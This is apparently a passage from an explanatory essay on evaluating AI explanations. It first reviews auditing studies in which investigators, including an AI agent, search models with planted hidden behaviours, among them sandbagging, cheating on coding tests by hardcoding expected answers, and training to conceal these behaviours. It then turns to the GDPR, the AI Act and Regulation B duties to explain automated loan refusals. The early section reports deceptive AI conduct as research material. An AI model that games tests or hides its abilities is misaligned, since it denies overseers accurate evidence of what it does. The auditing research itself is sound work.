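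Team 3 was allowed to use information about the model's internals but did not. It differed from the unsuccessful team 4 mainly in having access to the training data. This comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background. The data also made the game easier than a real audit might be, because about one text in 10,000 openly described the invented errors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a copy of the model so that others can test their own tools on it.

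### Repeating the search with AI investigators

A human team can't play the game again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which succeeded if any guess was right.

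| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the best tool, in which a second model writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus a method that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool needed no access to the model's internals, though tools that used them helped with some models. For example, the agent recognised a planted scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But two of the tools that didn't use the internals raised the number to 15.

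Some tools produced the right information without improving the result. One model had a planted habit of cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. This resembles the gap between information and understanding that Speith and Langer want researchers to test for. In other cases, the tool distracted the agent. Models that researchers had altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then spent time investigating.

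The scoring is generous because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Every model also had a planted fault, so the study couldn't test whether the agent would clear a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. Its auditors had to decide which of five models were concealing abilities during tests. In the first round, they classified only one correctly, missing one of the two that were and accusing all three harmless ones. With more methods in the second round, they got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. One team and five models can't establish a reliable error rate, but the result shows why a study should count false accusations.

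Researchers also need to check that the fault is really there. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their main models showed the planted behaviour more than the unmodified model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard for 13 models from the collection. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than in an unmodified model, even at the low end of the margin of error. Only seven passed. If a planted behaviour hardly ever appears, an auditor's failure to find it is only weak evidence that the auditor's tools are poor.

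### From planted faults to unknown ones

A real auditor doesn't know whether a model has a fault, or what kind. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests tools in a similar way, says it is unclear whether a tool that helps people find planted behaviours will also help them find ones that arise naturally.

Planted faults could be easier or harder to find than ordinary ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces inside it, whereas an ordinary fault may result from many small influences in the data. But the researchers also trained these models to hide their behaviour, which most scoring models are not trained to do. A tool's success rate on planted faults could therefore overstate or understate how well it will work in practice.

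AuditBench gives reason to doubt that even the ranking of tools would carry over, because the results changed with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they had trained models on documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. When they had used examples of the behaviour and the stronger of two kinds of training in concealment, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that such results carry over to faults nobody planted.

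The bank's experiment with 20 scoring models would have the same limitation, since it covers only penalties for certain areas. Researchers could reduce it by asking outsiders to choose a wide range of faults and keeping the list secret from the people who design the explanations. They could also take old models whose faults were discovered only after years of use and give them to auditors who haven't heard of the case. There may not be many such models, but nobody would have to invent their faults.

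Until such tests exist, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If an audit would find the fault 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did, and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers that chance to about 10%. At the 22% average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, a clean report would lower it only to about 16%.

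## Testing whether a legal duty to explain has been met

When a bank's software refuses a loan without meaningful human involvement, EU law entitles the applicant to an explanation, even if no one suspects a fault. A regulator or court may later have to decide whether the bank's explanation was good enough, and the answer depends on which rule applies.

### Who owes an explanation to whom

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the AI Act is its general law on AI. Regulation B implements the American law against discrimination in lending.

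| Rule | Who owes the duty | What they must provide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation using the data, to the person concerned | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions | In force |
| GDPR Article 22 | The same | Where it allows such decisions by contract or consent, a human review and a chance to contest the decision | In force |
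| AI Act Article 13 | The system's provider, to the organisation that uses it | A system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act Article 14 | Mainly the provider | A design that lets people oversee the system and override it | The same |
| AI Act Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
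| Regulation B | The lender, to the refused applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | In force |

Articles 13 and 14 give the applicant nothing directly. Their purpose is to let the bank's staff understand the score and disagree with it.

Regulation B requires less explanation than its wording suggests. A lender can't explain a denial just by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But according to the official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

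The commentary also accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. The last column below uses the second method, with invented averages.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
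| Income | +1 | 0 | +1.8 |
| Debt | −3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Years in job | +0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Postcode risk | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

This person falls short by 3 points on debt and 1 on postcode when compared with all applicants. Compared with those who just passed, the largest gaps are 1.8 on debt and 0.8 on income. The bank may use either method, so a letter with two reasons could cite either debt and postcode or debt and income.

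### A refused phone contract

Only recital 71 of the GDPR, part of its non-binding introduction, uses the word "explanation" for what an organisation owes someone after an automated decision. Lawyers therefore disputed for years whether a right to an explanation existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed that it does.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

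The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of such an explanation is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. It must be concise and intelligible, and let them understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. However, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, as a counterfactual explanation does.

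The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the duty. Even a clearly written explanation would fail if it described equal weights when the agency had used unequal ones.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The CJEU ruled that national law cannot impose a blanket ban on access. A company that claims secrecy must hand the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

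An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the customer's values and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. A company would have reason to resist. If the invented bank disclosed the inputs and scores of five sufficiently different applicants, anyone who knew that the score was a weighted sum could work out all four weights and any constant. Showing the same list to a judge would allow the check without publishing the formula.

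### The position in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the AI Act's duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These uses include assessing creditworthiness, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

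It is hard to determine how the amended timetable affects the right to an explanation in Article 86. The timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed parts.

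Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry published a legal opinion, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025). It reports that most commentators read Article 86 together with the exceptions in the classification article. If the two belong together, the right to an explanation can hardly work while one of them is suspended.

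Under the transitional rule, the Act covers a high-risk system put into service before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500. Any scoring system that a bank uses today was put into service before that date. This is another reason why an applicant refused this month would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 could still matter later because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, it applies to any use capable of substantially influencing the result. They add that the CJEU narrowed the gap between Article 86 and the GDPR in 2023, when it held that Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a credit agency's score if a lender's decision depends heavily on it. Adding a loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends is therefore unlikely to exempt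 a bank from Article 22. The National Law Review also warns that routine approval of a system's recommendations probably won't count as human intervention.

The most detailed official advice on explanations is a draft that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft distinguishes a general explanation, which everyone should receive in advance, from a specific one given on request. The specific explanation must cover the personal data used, the weight of each factor and how the data relate to the decision. The draft recommends giving a short explanation first, with more detail for those who want it. The authority planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

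In August the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, and that the authority also found Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber disputes part of this, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine was under appeal in November, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

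The fine shows that ignoring these duties can be expensive, but it gives little guidance on how good an explanation must be. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), drivers didn't know that software had made the decisions. Their case differs from that of a bank customer who receives a poor explanation.

British law has been more permissive since 2025, according to Mills & Reeve, though organisations must still tell people about automated decisions and offer a way to contest them. In the United States, Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state has since replaced, provided for a statement of the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal.

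### Four tests of a refusal letter

Suppose the hypothetical bank operates in the EU and wants to know whether its letter meets the GDPR duty. It can turn the CJEU's account of the explanation's purpose into tasks an applicant should be able to do.

| Ability | Participants | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what decided the case | 340 people who recently applied for credit, each given the file of an invented applicant | Share who know whether an average postcode rating would have reversed the refusal | A letter with the decision and the applicant's data, but no explanation |
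| Find an error in the data | The same people, with a second file and supporting documents | Share of decisive errors reported, and share of correct files wrongly reported | The same data and documents, without an explanation |
| Contest the decision | The same people, who write complaints, and bank reviewers who don't know which letter prompted them | Share of mistaken refusals reversed, and share of sound ones reversed | Complaints from people without an explanation |
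| Change the outcome | Real refused applicants, who receive one of two letters at random | Share approved within a year, and share of those who repay | A letter that explains the refusal but gives no advice |

In the first test, the postcode rating should decide half the cases, so that people who always blame it get 50% right. If people without an explanation also score 50%, then with 170 people in each group, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%.

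The comparison letter in the second test includes the applicant's data because people have a right to check their own data whether or not they receive an explanation. The CJEU noted that this right comes from a different part of Article 15. Leaving the data out of the comparison letter would make the explanation look more useful than it is.

An explanation can still help people find errors. Suppose the bank rated the original applicant's former address, with a risk of 0.5, instead of their current one, which is rated −1. The corrected score is 0.5, so the bank should have approved the loan. Someone who sees an old address in their file may not bother to report it unless they know the bank rates addresses.

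The third test can mislead if the bank counts only the refusals that people challenge. Suppose 100 of the bank's 10,000 refusals a year are mistaken, 20 of those applicants complain, and 15 win. The bank could report that 75% of justified complaints succeed, although 85 mistaken refusals still stand. To find the mistakes that nobody complained about, it would have to recheck a random sample of refusals; a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 mistaken ones. Rechecking would also reveal if a letter made people less inclined to appeal, as the explanations did in the Dublin court experiment.

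The GDPR doesn't give applicants a right to a loan next time, so a letter could fail the fourth test and still be lawful. For applicants, though, this may be the most useful test. The bank should count everyone who received each letter, not only those who reapply, because those who reapply are probably the ones whose finances improved most. As with the recommendation measure from Kenny and colleagues, a letter then gets credit only when people follow its advice and benefit from it.

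The bank also has to honour its advice. If it tells the applicant to cut their debt to 1/6 and meanwhile raises the weight on debt from 3 to 4, they will score −0.17 even if they follow the advice exactly, and the bank will refuse them again.

### Which explanations would pass

The table gives predictions about how common kinds of explanation would do on three of the tests. Contesting a decision depends largely on the first two.

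| Explanation | What decided the case | Finding an error | Changing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula alone | Fails for most readers | Fails, because it contains none of the applicant's data | Fails for most readers |
| The four contributions alone | Fails without the approval threshold | Helps people decide where to look | Fails, because it gives no amounts to aim for |
| "A lower debt of 1/6 would have been enough" | Passes for debt only | Helps only with errors in the debt figure | Passes, if the applicant can pay off the debt |
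| The recorded data, contributions and threshold in plain words, with sufficient changes and a contact for reviews | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |

There are practical as well as legal reasons not to publish the formula alone. It has only four terms, so it is hardly the "complex mathematical formula" that the CJEU had in mind, but few applicants know their debt in standard deviations. If the average debt is £4,000 and one standard deviation is £6,000, the applicant owes £10,000, and the bank could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed £5,000. The Dutch draft makes a similar point with a model that prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the draft treats such small models as easy to explain.

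The counterfactual about debt doesn't mention the postcode, although the CJEU requires the applicant to be able to understand which of their data the bank used. Adding "with your other details unchanged" wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what the other details are.

The draft discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals for larger models but, according to PPC Land, warns that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. The draft is even stricter about opaque models, whose outputs no current technique can adequately explain. Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using them are unlikely to meet their duty to explain.

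This may be too pessimistic for loans. A bank can rerun even a huge neural network with a lower debt figure and see whether the decision changes, and the CJEU accepted that information of this kind could be sufficient. This becomes difficult when there are many inputs. A bank that uses four can report how much each would have to change to alter the decision, but one that uses 2,000 has to choose which changes to mention.

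The draft also rules out asking a language model to explain itself. In its example, a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer without describing the system. PPC Land reports that the draft's reason is that a model can't evaluate its own parameters. That claim may be too sweeping given the results from Mayne and colleagues, but the explanations in their experiments were badly wrong too often to be a good basis for a legal right.

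### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues made the most serious objection to using post-hoc explanations to meet legal duties in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They call a context adversarial when the party explaining a decision and the party receiving the explanation have opposing interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan wants its decision to stand, while the applicant wants to overturn it.

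Their argument begins with the disagreement problem, the conflict between post-hoc explanations of the same decision. Because there is no agreed way to tell which explanation is correct, a bank can pick the one that suits it without stating anything false. For example, if the bank expected trouble over postcodes, it could choose, of Regulation B's two methods, the one that compares applicants with those who just passed, and cite income as the second reason.

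In their view, an outside examiner with enough access to the model to check whether an explanation is right usually wouldn't need the explanation, because the examiner could test the model directly for discrimination or error.

A regulator could fix the method and the baseline in advance. This would remove most of the bank's freedom to choose, but every lender's explanations would then miss the same factors. For example, if the regulator chose people who barely passed as the baseline, no letter with two reasons would mention the postcode in cases like this one.

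A stronger reply is that some statements are easy to check. If the bank claims that it would have approved the loan had the applicant's debts been £5,000, a court can order it to rerun the application with that figure. The bank can still choose which true statements to make, for example by mentioning debt and omitting the postcode. But the law can require it to disclose every input it used and to answer the applicant's own "what if" questions, such as whether an average postcode would have changed the decision.

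Bordt, Finck and colleagues are probably right that an examiner with full access has better tools than a SHAP chart. But the applicant doesn't have that access, and nobody can examine every refusal. A letter that can be checked helps the applicant decide whether to ask for an examination. The Dutch draft illustrates this with a Finnish case. According to PPC Land, an automated system refused a man a loan, and when he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language.

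### Advice that helps and misleads

The Finnish man could not change his sex or his first language, so a letter that only gave suggestions about what he could change would have left out the evidence of discrimination, as in the earlier example of age.

The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh criticise this approach in *Explanation Hacking* (2024). They argue that once designers select explanations because they are feasible and actionable, the selection can start to serve other purposes, which undermines the ethical case for offering recourse. They think explanations should aim at understanding instead.

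A bank that rates neighbourhoods could easily hide this from a refused applicant without lying. Advice such as "Pay off £5,000 and apply again" directs attention to the applicant's own finances and implies that the refusal was their responsibility. This may suit the bank if it also sells debt-consolidation products. An applicant who follows the advice may get the loan without learning about the neighbourhood ratings.

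The advice can also be correct about the score but bad for the applicant. The formula has no term for savings, so someone might empty their emergency savings to pay off debt. Their score would improve by 2.5 points, but they could be less able to cope with losing their job.

But a refused applicant may have rent to pay and little interest in how the model works. A letter that only helped them understand the model, and left out a realistic route to approval, would also serve them badly. The bank can put the two kinds of information in separate parts of the letter, with everything that affected the decision in one and changes the applicant could make in the other. It should test the two parts separately, because good results on the fourth test could hide poor results on the first.

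### From legal words to technical properties

Legal experts and computer scientists have tried to work out which technical properties an explanation needs to satisfy the law. For *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert sorted the Act's requirements by features such as who receives the explanation and whether it concerns a single output. The team then marked faithfulness, robustness and low complexity as mandatory, desirable or unspecified for each requirement. Finally, they rated explanation methods on the same properties and ranked them by their potential to comply.

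The ranking could help a company narrow down its options, but it relies partly on qualitative judgement because, according to the paper, no general numerical measure of these properties works across all methods. In addition, a single expert did the legal sorting.

A larger problem is that all three properties describe the explanation, while the GDPR duty concerns what a person can do with it. For example, the second applicant's letter, which mentions only debt, could score well on all three and still leave someone who wants to contest the refusal unaware of the postcode rating that decided it.

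Different laws also require explanations to have different properties. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz and colleagues compared the requirements in several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that existing methods don't fully satisfy these requirements, especially on correctness and on estimating how certain an explanation is. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) found similar variety in EU and French law. It identified five purposes for explanations, ranging from contesting a decision to controlling a system's performance, and four audiences, ranging from data scientists to judges. Anyone claiming that an explanation method "complies with the law" would need to specify the purpose and audience.

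*The explanation dialogues* (2025) took the more direct approach of showing explanations to legal scholars and asking for their reasoning about the GDPR. The scholars criticised how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained and how well they would help someone exercise their rights. Their overall views ranged from scepticism to optimism. The study also found that the scholars may not have fully understood the explanations' technical properties, so a lawyer's approval doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Legal scholars also can't show whether applicants would understand the letter. The bank would need engineers to check the contributions, lawyers to check that nothing required is missing, and applicants to take the tests.

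### Should "meaningful" have a pass mark?

A pass mark would make the duty more predictable. A bank could check whether its template was acceptable before sending 10,000 letters, and couldn't decide afterwards that whatever it had sent was meaningful. Langer, Lazar and Baum argued for concrete standards in human oversight for the same reason.

No single score could measure everything "meaningful" means in law. The CJEU compared the GDPR's language versions and found that the Dutch word for "meaningful" emphasises usefulness, the Romanian one relevance and the Spanish one importance, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so a comprehension score would leave out usefulness, relevance and importance.

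An average score can also hide the fact that some people don't understand the letter. Suppose the pass mark is 80% correct answers. If fluent readers make up 90% of participants and score 85%, and the rest score 40%, the overall score is 80.5%. The template passes even though the second group got most answers wrong. Each person in that group has their own right to an intelligible explanation, which other people's good results don't satisfy.

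A pass mark therefore works better for approving a template than for deciding an individual case. A regulator could require a minimum score in every large group of readers and treat a bank that met it as having made a reasonable start. An applicant who still didn't understand could ask for further explanation, and a court could examine what that person had been given.

Standards bodies have published principles and frameworks more often than thresholds for passing. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out four principles: a system should give reasons, make them meaningful to their audience, reflect its own process accurately and operate only within its limits. The document doesn't specify how many readers must understand the reasons. Standard 7001 from the engineering association IEEE, also published in 2021, goes further. It defines levels of transparency from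 0 to 5 for several groups of stakeholders, so an assessor can check which level a system reaches. TS 6254, a 2025 specification from the international bodies ISO and IEC, describes objectives and approaches for explainability.

IEEE's levels are the closest of these to something a court could use, but they mostly concern what a system provides. A bank could reach a high level by offering detailed explanations that its applicants don't understand. European standards for the AI Act would carry more legal weight, because companies that follow them can be presumed to comply with the Act. The European Union gave the delay in these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The GDPR duty doesn't depend on any of these standards, so a bank that refuses loans automatically already has to answer requests for an explanation, normally within a month.
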